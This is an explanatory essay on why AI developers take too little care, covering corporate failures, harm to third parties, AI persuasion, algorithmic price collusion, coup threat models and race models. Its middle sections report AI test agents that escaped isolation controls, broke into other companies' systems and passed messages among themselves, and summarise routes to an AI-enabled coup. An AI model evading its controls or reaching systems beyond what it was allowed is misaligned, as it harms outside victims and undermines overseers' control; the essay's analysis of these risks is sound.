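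House prices rose very fast in 2021. According to *Zillow's Zeal to Outbid for Homes Backfires in Flipping Fumble*, a press report on CRETech, Zillow adjusted its algorithms to make higher offers, and so many sellers accepted that it had to stop making new offers. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. Fortune (2021) pointed out that pricing algorithms often learn from past data, which may be a poor guide to future prices, and that Zillow had bought heavily just as the market cooled. Year-on-year growth in sales of homes in what seems to have been Zillow's main price range fell from 48% in May to about 3% later.

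The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that Zillow at first blamed a labour shortage. On 2 November it announced that it would close the business. Zillow Group (2021) reduced the value of its homes by about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for every home it bought in the quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. The chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices were far less predictable than the company had anticipated. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* described the difficulty as forecasting six months or more ahead.

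Most of the loss fell on Zillow and its shareholders. The people who sold houses to it did well. About a quarter of its staff lost their jobs, and it must have outbid some ordinary buyers, but Zillow still had a strong financial incentive to forecast accurately.

### Where self-interest falls short

Both companies had strong reasons to be careful, yet each lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Zillow may have taken a reasonable gamble that went badly, though it bought three homes for every one it sold before discovering how poor its forecasts were. It is hard to say the same of Knight, because the precautions it lacked would have cost so little.

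An operator acts on the loss it expects, which may be very different from the loss it faces. Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could also send out mistaken orders. In August 2012 it lost $460 million, about 60 times as much. In the model, a firm that expects a failure to cost $7.5 million when it would really cost $460 million accepts about 60 times the right chance of failure. It would make the same choice if it knew the true loss but could pass 98% of it to others.

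A firm that has misjudged a risk to itself at least wants to discover the error, but learning from its mistakes protects it only if it can survive the first serious one. Zillow stopped buying homes when it saw its losses, and it still had $3.2 billion in cash and investments. Knight also discovered its mistake, but the losses nearly destroyed it.

AI developers are probably worse placed than Knight was to find faults, since a second technician could have found Knight's missing code by checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says that developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, or give firm numerical assurances that it will avoid a particular harm. It describes research in which language models trained to sound warm made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors, including unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as more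 reliable models on standard tests. A developer that relied on those scores would have seen no reason to take more care.

Managers' interests can also differ from their company's. Askell and colleagues mention poor corporate governance as one source of bad decisions about risk. Suppose a launch has a 90% chance of earning $20 million and a 10% chance of losing $300 million. On average, launching loses the company $12 million. But a manager who receives 1% of any profit and pays nothing towards a loss gains $180,000 on average, and will want to launch. Managers can also lose their jobs and reputations, which makes the gamble less attractive. There is little sign that pay explains what happened at Knight, where the SEC's findings are about missing checks and limits.

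When the developer sells its tool, the customer bears the loss *h*. This need not matter if customers can tell how safe the tool is. In the example, they would pay less for a riskier tool by exactly their expected loss, so the developer would still maximise its profit by buying 2.3 units of care. But if customers can't tell, they pay the same however much care the developer takes, so each unit of care reduces its profit. The developer therefore buys none, and the customer's expected loss is 10, although spending 2.3 on care would have cut it to 1.

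Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which passengers cannot judge for themselves. Companies that expect to deal with the same customers for years may still take care, to protect their reputations or avoid lawsuits. These incentives work better when failures are easy to recognise, but Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers often do not disclose safety problems that arose during development or their models' results on internal tests.

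### Harm to strangers

Despite these exceptions, some people think harm to strangers is what matters most. *AI governance*, an essay by Dafoe (2020) on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes competition as pushing decision-makers to cut corners on safety. A reader objected in the comments that competition often makes products safer, since people pay extra for safe cars and baby products. The reader agreed that competition would make AI less safe, but only because unsafe AI puts third parties at risk. If it threatened only its developers and their customers, the reader argued, "AI safety would not be a big problem."

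Another commenter replied that car makers had taken decades to fit seat belts as standard. The first reader answered that buyers hadn't wanted them, and quoted a figure that only 2% of Ford buyers took a $27 seat belt option. That supports the claim that companies give customers the safety they ask for. But it also suggests that customers may not ask for much safety, even when they are the ones in danger and can understand the product.

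Dafoe objected instead that he had been thinking partly of the developer's own safety, and that a competitor can rationally accept more danger to itself to keep up. He agreed that harm to others could make the problem much worse.

Knight is a counterexample to the claim that self-interest makes operators careful. It better supports a more modest claim, that operators who endanger only themselves do limited damage to the world. Knight's mistake was enormous for the firm, but the firm itself bore most of the loss. Nothing similar limits the damage from a tool that can harm millions of people with no connection to its developer.

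An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, described AI companies' incentives as "privatized profits but socialized harms", and added that the staff of each company are at risk from the recklessness of all the others. On that view, developers are third parties to one another, and even a company that looks after itself perfectly remains exposed. This is one person's opinion, but it follows from the model if a failure at one company can harm the others.

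Bengio and colleagues call the result a market failure. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. As an example of harm to third parties, they describe a system that helps someone make sexual images of a person without consent, which causes the victim psychological and social harm.

Each of these features can make a large loss look small to the company that causes it. If a faulty system costs ten million people $50 each, the total is $500 million, but hardly anyone will go to court over $50. A company that discounts future costs at 10% a year treats $990 million of damage in 20 years as about $147 million today, and the managers who made the decision may have left long before then. Harm from AI is especially hard to trace, because one company may train the model, another build a product on it, a third deploy that product and a user type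 in the request. If victims can prove who was responsible in only one case in ten, and the company pays in full each time, its expected bill is a tenth of the harm.

Even that would make a large difference. In the table, an operator that pays for a tenth of the harm to others doubles its spending on care, which cuts the expected harm to them from 99 to about 9. Paying for the first part of the harm brings most of the reduction because early precautions remove a lot of risk for what they cost. It is uncertain whether courts can make operators pay even a tenth, and a company that goes bankrupt cannot pay more than it owns.

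Knight's loss fell on one firm within an hour, and it was clear whose software was responsible, so it had none of the features that Bengio and colleagues describe. Zillow's loss took a few months to appear, but it appeared in Zillow's own accounts. If companies can miss dangers as direct as these, they are likely to do worse with harm that reaches strangers slowly and through several other companies. The model also assumes that harm comes from failure, so more care always helps the people at risk. But a tool can hurt others by doing exactly what its operator wants, and the operator would then not want to prevent the harm.

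## What changes when a tool can shift economic or political outcomes?

A developer's care can protect other people from a tool's failures, but not from harm the tool does when it works as intended. Software that sets rents can hurt tenants in both ways. It can malfunction and send a whole building the wrong bills, or it can work and find the highest rent each tenant will pay. More testing would prevent some of the wrong bills, but it would also make the software better at raising rents.

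### Failures that reach strangers

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could attack software, to decide what safeguards a released version would need. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its products have, and relied on controls meant to isolate the models from the internet. The models got around those controls, and some searched other companies' computers for answers to the test.

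The break-in didn't improve the scores of the agents, which were copies of a model, each working on its own task. Most of them already had the answer the test asked for, but they kept going because they expected the scoring program to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the models it offers the public and didn't yet know who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, about a week after the break-in, and OpenAI connected the two the next day. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging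 Face to cancel some credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. One of its teams had seen an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating.

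Hugging Face had to clean up after the attack, with staff working round the clock to rebuild machines and replace credentials. It also brought in outside specialists. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models from other developers, but the models' safety filters, which were meant to prevent misuse, blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators instead used a model with public weights on their own machines.

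The incident also disrupted OpenAI, which locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its training runs. But the customers it depends on for revenue lost no data and their service continued as normal, so they had little direct reason to complain. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may reassure people about the agent's aims, but Hugging Face still had to rebuild its machines.

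Other developers then found similar cases. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three organisations whose systems its Claude models had entered, and it began notifying them on 27 July. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three hadn't noticed. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic had reviewed 141,000 test runs.

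Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had broken into another company's systems during a test by Irregular, a security firm that had also partnered with Anthropic on its tests. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that had let the model reach the internet. On 18 September Google reported that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems the previous May. KTVU says Google disclosed this after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

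A victim that doesn't notice the harm can't complain, sue or warn others. The consequences for the developer then depend on whether it checks its own records and what it does with what it finds. To its credit, Anthropic did check its records, though after OpenAI's disclosure had shown what to look for.

In all of these cases, the developer and the victim both wanted to avoid the break-ins. None of the companies gained from them, and better isolation would have spared both sides. These cases fit the accident model, in which a company takes too little care because others bear much of the harm. But a thief who ran the same models to steal Hugging Face's data would have considered the break-in a success, and more testing would have made the thief's next attempt more likely to succeed.

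### When the tool works

Suppose that each time a tool works, its operator gains 5 and other people together lose 8, and that a failed run affects no one. Each success is then a net loss of 3. The table shows the results of 100 runs as the tool becomes more reliable.

| Successful runs | Operator's gain | Others' loss | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | 400 | −150 |
| 80 | 400 | 640 | −240 |
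| 99 | 495 | 792 | −297 |

The operator would pay up to 150 for testing that raised the number of successes from 50 to 80. That testing would leave other people worse off by another 240. Counting everyone's gains and losses, it would be best not to run the tool, so the best amount of testing is none.

Making the operator pay for some of the harm also works less well here. In the accident model, charging it for a tenth of the harm to others removed most of that harm. In this example, an operator that pays a tenth of the 8 that others lose still keeps 4.2 from each success, so it carries on. It stops only when it has to pay more than five-eighths of their loss. If courts catch one case in four, they have to charge more than 20 for each case they catch, two and a half times the harm, to stop the operator.

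Many tools can harm other people both when they fail and when they work. Suppose outsiders lose 20 when a tool fails and 8 when it works. They would welcome testing that turned a failure into a success, because it would reduce their loss by 12, even though they would rather the operator switched the tool off. A law that charged the operator only for accidents would also encourage more successes, which helps outsiders only if they lose more when the tool fails than when it works.

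A loss to some people isn't always a loss overall, though. A bakery that uses an optimisation tool to cut its costs might gain 5, take 8 in profit from its rivals and save its customers 10. That is a total gain of 7, and the rivals' loss is part of ordinary competition. In the table, a tool is harmful when others' gains don't make up for the losses.

### Persuasion

Persuasion can help or harm people, depending on what the operator wants them to believe or do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive AI has become in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an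 AI about something unrelated.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did, compared with 6.9 points for professional canvassers. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but the AI was still more persuasive.

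The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, down from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinion moved.

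Accuracy mattered much less. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and both were about equally associated with a change of opinion. An operator that only wants to change minds therefore has a reason to have its system make more claims, but little reason to check them. If it tests the system on how well it persuades, false claims that persuade people will pass the test.

In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the average gift was about 21 pence higher with the AI and about 7 pence higher with the canvassers. A gift to a children's charity is presumably a good outcome, but a fraudster could ask for money in the same way.

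Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations had gone too. This limits the danger, though someone who wants to win a vote needs the effect to last only until polling day. Attention is probably a bigger limit, because the participants were paid to take part, and few voters would spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a campaign's chatbot.

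Hackenburg and colleagues expect that the influence gained from persuasive AI could go to rich campaigns and companies, or to the developers themselves. A developer chooses which positions its model will argue for, so it could tilt a debate even if both sides had equal access to the model. Cheap persuasion might also help small charities compete with large ones. The experiments measured how persuasive the systems are, so they don't show who will end up using them.

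### Prices that nobody agreed on

The losers are easier to identify with pricing software. Two competing shops each have a reason to undercut the other, which keeps prices down. If both keep prices high instead, they earn more at their customers' expense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) asked whether simple programs would learn to keep prices high without being told to.

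Each program in their simulated market could choose from 15 prices and remembered what both sellers had charged in the previous period. It kept a table with a score for every price in every such situation, 3,375 scores in all. After each sale it updated one of them:

new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best score available next)

The program used Q-learning, in which *α* sets how much it learns from each result and *δ* sets how much weight it gives to future profit. It mostly charged the price with the best score, but at first it often tried others at random.

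The researchers measured profit on a scale from 0%, what the firms would earn if they competed, to 100%, what a single monopolist would earn. In the main experiments the programs reached between 70% and 90%. If one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again. When the researchers lowered *δ*, the weight the programs gave to future profits, from 0.95 to 0.35, later retaliation mattered little and profit dropped to 16%. That is good evidence that the threat of retaliation kept prices high, and that the programs hadn't just failed to learn how to compete.

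However, they learned very slowly. With typical settings they needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, or 19 months if they changed prices every minute. A real firm would probably have given up before then, and its competitors would have changed too.

Large language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two simulated firms each used a pricing agent based on GPT-4. The agents' instructions made long-run profit the top priority but didn't suggest cooperating with the competitor or avoiding a price war. Over 300 periods, the agents settled on prices above the competitive level. When the instructions repeated the importance of profit, total profits came close to a monopolist's. When the instructions mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive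 level.

The agents wrote plans for themselves between periods, which let the researchers test why this happened. They reran the market from an earlier point, replacing an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The researchers found similar results with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

A shopkeeper could buy such an agent with no intention of colluding. The developer could test it thoroughly, find that it raises the shopkeeper's profits, and take that as proof that it works well. Both would be right about the product, but the shop's customers would pay more.

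The result may not carry over to markets where firms use very different software. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that a language model tried to signal cooperation to a Q-learning program through its prices, but the program couldn't interpret the signals and high prices didn't hold. Fish and colleagues say their results survive when firms use different pricing agents, so it is uncertain how different the software must be to prevent sustained high prices. They also cite a 2026 study by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, which found that markups (the gap between price and cost) grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. Collusion could explain this, but so could software that is better at judging demand.

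### Systems that each do as they are told

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) that harm caused by interactions between many companies' AI systems will get too little attention. A company that sells an AI assistant has a commercial reason to make it follow instructions, because customers will leave if it doesn't. The company has a much weaker reason to prevent harm from these interactions, because no customer can trace that harm to a single seller. A company that changed its own product would also pay the full cost of the change while removing only a small part of the problem.

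The pricing experiments are a small example. Each agent follows its user's instructions, and it takes two of them to keep prices high. In a later essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Critch imagined the same process in a whole economy. Companies hand over more and more of their management to AI and trade mostly with one another. They become very productive, and people gradually lose track of what the companies are doing. By the time people realise that production is using up things they need to live, such as drinking water, nobody can stop it.

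The commercial incentive to make AI obey did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models got around the company's controls. Critch could answer that OpenAI immediately put more money into the problem, as his argument predicts. The incident also involved agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They found a way to leave each other messages, divided up the work and sometimes adopted each other's goals, which let them do things that probably no single agent could have done. OpenAI could reconstruct this because it held all the records. If the agents had belonged to five companies, each company would have held only part of the records and had a reason to blame the others.

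Critch's argument is weaker where customers can demand protection from other people's systems. A firm buying from an AI seller will want an agent that can't be cheated, and developers can earn money by supplying one. The people who lose in the pricing experiments have no such agent and aren't party to the sale of the software. Critch's economy would require nearly everyone to be in a similar position, including the companies' owners, who also need resources such as drinking water.

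### Courts, customers and voters

People who lose out can also fight back. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. It alleged that the software used private information from competing landlords to set rents, and had features that limited how far rents could fall. Under a settlement the department announced in November 2025, RealPage must stop using competing landlords' private data when it recommends a rent. Any private data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old, and it must accept a court-appointed monitor.

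*NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reports that a federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage. *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (Mealey's, 2026) covers the final judgment concerning LivCor, one of the landlords in the same litigation. The government had sued under President Biden (Rico, 2025), so the case continued through a change of administration, and politicians of both parties have tenants among their voters.

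The settlement stops the conduct but does much less to make it unprofitable. According to Rico, RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing. In the example where a success gains the operator 5 and costs others 8, an operator that expects to stop when caught but keep its earnings still has an incentive to start. Tenants can bring their own lawsuits, which may change this incentive. The settlement also does not establish whether the software raised rents, or by how much.

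RealPage was a fairly easy target because landlords gave their private information to one company. Programs like those that Calvano and colleagues studied share only public prices. Competition law usually targets agreements, and here there isn't one. Officials have begun to prepare for this. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who told lawyers in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." By that standard, companies must understand their software, but a company could understand it perfectly without having made an agreement with anyone.

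Customers help restrain a tool's operator when they lose from its use, but less so when they share in the gains, as landlords do when software raises rents. Tenants can move, but that gives them little protection if most landlords nearby use similar software. Journalists can add some pressure, as the Wall Street Journal's inquiry to Google did. All of these responses take time and need courts, elections and newspapers that the operator doesn't control.

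### Seizing power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group take control of a state. In the past, this required soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the government and police to deal with protesters, and enough of them could stop the attempt by refusing. If AI systems could do this work, the group would need far fewer people, and the remaining soldiers and officials would have much less power to stop the attempt.

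The paper describes several ways this could happen. A head of government might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. The staff of an AI company might secretly train a model to serve them, then sell it to an unsuspecting army. Or a few people might have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers. These people could be the leaders of an AI company, who would have such a system before anyone outside knew it existed.

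Ordinary care about reliability makes a coup easier, because one that relied on systems which often broke down would be unlikely to work. Restricted release protects against misuse by strangers, but it also leaves fewer people in control of the most powerful systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with a coup whoever gives the order, let outsiders check for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions so that no small group has them alone.

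No group has used AI to seize a state, and the argument that one could depends on large assumptions. AI would have to be good enough to replace most of the people whose cooperation a coup needs, and armies and governments would have to give it those jobs without adequate safeguards. Opponents with similar systems might be able to resist. Better persuasion alone probably wouldn't be enough for a takeover, since its effects fade within months. But if the assumptions did hold, courts and voters could do little afterwards, because the group would control the institutions meant to punish it.

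### A very large prize

In 2011, Karnofsky also feared that a person would use an AI adviser to take control of the world. In his published exchange with Tallinn, he thought the adviser would be safe with a well-meaning user, particularly one willing to accept checks and balances from other people.

He then said that if he were greedy, he would improve such a tool's predictions until it found a plan for taking over the world that was fast and reliable enough, then stop and read the plan. In this scenario, he uses the tool very carefully, which makes him more dangerous to everyone else.

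The accident model gives the same result. Suppose a failure costs the operator 10 and a success is worth 10,000 to it. A failure now costs it the prize as well, so the operator chooses *x* to minimise

*x* + (10 + 10,000)e^(−*x*)

With the prize, the developer takes ln(10,010), or about 9.2, units of care, compared with 2.3 without it. This lowers the chance of failure from roughly 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000. If success gives the operator control of a country, the extra care makes the takeover more likely to work.

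That assumes the operator can buy as much reliability as it likes. If it can't, a large prize makes it willing to gamble. Suppose the operator owns 100 and would lose all of it if the attempt failed. With a chance *q* of winning 10,000, it comes out ahead on average when

10,000*q* > 100(1 − *q*)

which is true for any *q* above about 1%. The operator would accept a 99% chance of ruin, and nothing in the calculation reflects what either outcome does to anyone else. Threatening it with a larger fine doesn't help, because it can't lose more than it owns. If it wins, there may be nobody left to fine it.

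Most people don't think about money or power in this way. Someone who cares equally about every tenfold change in what they own would find falling from 100 to 1 about as bad as rising from 100 to 10,000 is good, so they would want better than even odds before taking that gamble. The bold gamble appeals mainly to people who value the last part of the prize almost as much as the first. They might include a leader who wants power for its own sake, but also one who sincerely believes that somebody worse will get it otherwise.

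Time also matters if the first group to switch on such a tool wins outright, as Karnofsky expected. If a rival has a 1% chance of winning on any given day, this operator loses about 100 on average for each extra day of testing, which is as much as everything it owns.

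## Why does competition push developers to take more risk?

A rival that might win any day is making the same calculation, and each side's haste gives the other a reason to hurry. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can show how much risk competitors will take.

In the accident model, an operator takes good care when it would bear most of the harm from a failure. Competition can outweigh this incentive. In the models that follow, developers accept a large chance of catastrophe even though it would ruin them along with everyone else.

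### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

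A team with a capability of 1.5 that takes full precautions scores 0.5. A rival with a capability of 1.2 can beat it by choosing any safety level below 0.7. The weaker team then wins, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to at least 30%.

Each team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

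Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Its best way to win is to go only just below, which gives it a payoff of almost *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*. Overtaking is therefore better for the runner-up when

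*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*)

which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. If the leader is more careful than that, the runner-up will cut its own precautions and overtake. The leader has no reason to be less careful, because that would only make its own AI more dangerous. Its safety level is therefore

*s* = the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*

which is also the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give.

Teams with the same abilities can take different risks depending on how they feel about losing. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.2, the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. At an enmity of 0.1 or less, the leader takes full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero.

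In the middle case, the leader's average payoff is 0.5 and the runner-up's is 0.4. Both would get twice as much, 1 and 0.8, if the leader took full precautions and the runner-up let it win. But the runner-up could then win with a safety level just under 0.9, which it would prefer to getting 0.8 by letting the leader win. The leader knows this, so it cuts its precautions first.

### More teams and more information

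The model also gives the average risk before anyone knows who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, capability usually decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting precautions. When *μ* is close to 0, the teams have almost equal capability, and in equilibrium they take no precautions.

The table applies the paper's formulas to the case where *μ* is 2 and enmity is 1.

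| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every row. When capabilities are public, this happens because the leader usually has a closer rival. Its average lead over the runner-up is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. When no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, a small cut in precautions improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount whether there are two teams or five. But a low safety level can hurt the team only if it wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five, so the cut is less likely to hurt it in the larger race.

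Information is dangerous because it lets teams see when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low. If its rivals are weak too, a reckless team wins. When everyone's capability is public, two strong teams that are almost level will also cut their precautions. If two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, they can't tell whether they are behind or whether the race is close, and in this example both take full precautions.

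However, adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team. With an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues also find that when enmity and *μ* are both low, the race can be safer if every team's capability is public than if each team knows only its own. They warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach agreements.

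### Races between states

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study the same question for states racing to use a dangerous military technology. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. Overall, the race is safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

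A state can also wait until it understands a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) includes this choice in a model of two states at different stages of development. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the state behind is not very capable, the state behind doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the gap is smaller, the state behind gambles on technology it doesn't yet understand. Catching up then reduces the danger to both states, because the state that was behind no longer needs to gamble to have a chance of winning.

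In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, when capabilities are public, the danger is always greatest if the top two teams are level. The two models therefore imply different policies towards a capable, hostile state that is slightly behind. Anything that closes the gap makes the race more dangerous in the Armstrong model but may make it safer in the other.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the chance of disaster. Suppose a state can deploy a modest version of a weapon with a 5% chance of disaster or a powerful version with a 20% chance. It considers 20% too dangerous, so it deploys the modest version. Its engineers then reduce the powerful version's risk to 12%. The state accepts that risk and switches, so the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 12%. Further safety improvements do reduce the danger, because the state already uses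 the powerful version and has nothing riskier to switch to.

Some bargains might prevent a race. *The IAEA Solution* describes one in which the leading state shares other technical discoveries and the trailing state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

### A small prize and a large risk

In 1942, physicists on the American atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might set off a chain reaction in the air or the oceans and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take any chance of this. After thinking about it, however, he was willing to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million. The economist Mattias Polborn (2025) tells this story in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* before presenting a model in which competitors accept far higher risks.

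Each player in Polborn's model decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but loosening them past some unknown point causes a catastrophe that destroys every player. The chance of catastrophe therefore depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions.

A player gets no extra safety from having tighter restrictions than the least restricted player. It can loosen them to match, which improves its chance of winning without adding to the danger. In any pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which nobody chooses at random), all the players therefore have the same restrictions, even if some want the prize much more than others. The player that wants it most determines how loose the restrictions are, because it has the strongest reason to loosen them further.

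Having no restrictions is always an equilibrium, because a player that adopted some alone would become weaker without reducing the danger. There may be safer equilibria, but even the safest can be very dangerous. Suppose two players compete for a prize worth a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to the technology's strength. If 10% more strength improves a player's odds of winning by about a third, Polborn's formula gives a 7% chance of catastrophe. If the same 10% multiplies its odds by about 17, the chance is 42%.

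In the second case, each player's expected loss from a catastrophe is about 39% of what it would lose if one happened. If both had kept to a safe level, each would have had an even chance of the prize and no danger. Both players understand the risk and care about it. But each would almost certainly lose the competition if it fell slightly behind, so both accept the danger and end up level.

Polborn finds that two is the most dangerous number of players, as long as the prize is worth less than avoiding a catastrophe. With five players, the 42% falls to 32%. This result differs from Armstrong and colleagues' because in Polborn's model the losing players' technology is also in use and can cause the catastrophe. A player that loosens its restrictions faces the full danger whether or not it wins, however many rivals it has. But with more rivals, a small increase in strength is less likely to win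 it the prize.

### Dividing an industry among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that more competitors increase the danger. In their model, an industry has a fixed pool of resources, and each firm divides its share between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first. When more firms share the same pool, the industry as a whole spends more on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives in a more dangerous form.

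Above a certain number of firms, they race to build AGI even though whoever succeeds can expect to lose by it. Suppose a firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and its rivals will cause one with a probability of 30% if it stays out of the race. Its average loss is then 30. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 35%, but it has a one-in-three chance of being first. Being first is worth 30 on average, so that chance is worth 10. Its average loss is now 35 minus 10, or 25, so it joins. It would still much prefer that nobody raced. Even the firm that comes first can expect to lose 5 on average, since being first is worth 30 but the average loss from catastrophe is 35.

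Wioletta Dziuda says firms would carry on "because other firms are racing" (UChicago Harris, 2026). This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions in going faster. A rule that slowed every company would let each one slow down without falling behind the others. But the same behaviour would also suit a company that wanted rules its smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow, so it isn't strong evidence for Dziuda's explanation.

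The model implies that limiting computing power could reduce the danger from AGI if many firms are competing, but increase it if there are only a few. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of them on safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources increase the danger.

### How much of the pressure comes from the prize?

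A developer might hurry because it wants its money sooner, because other people would bear much of the harm, or because it wants to beat its rivals. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these motives. The paper follows three AI companies from the point where AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. If it goes faster, safety research has less time to keep up. A catastrophe at any of the companies destroys the value of all three. If they avoid one, they compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning it.

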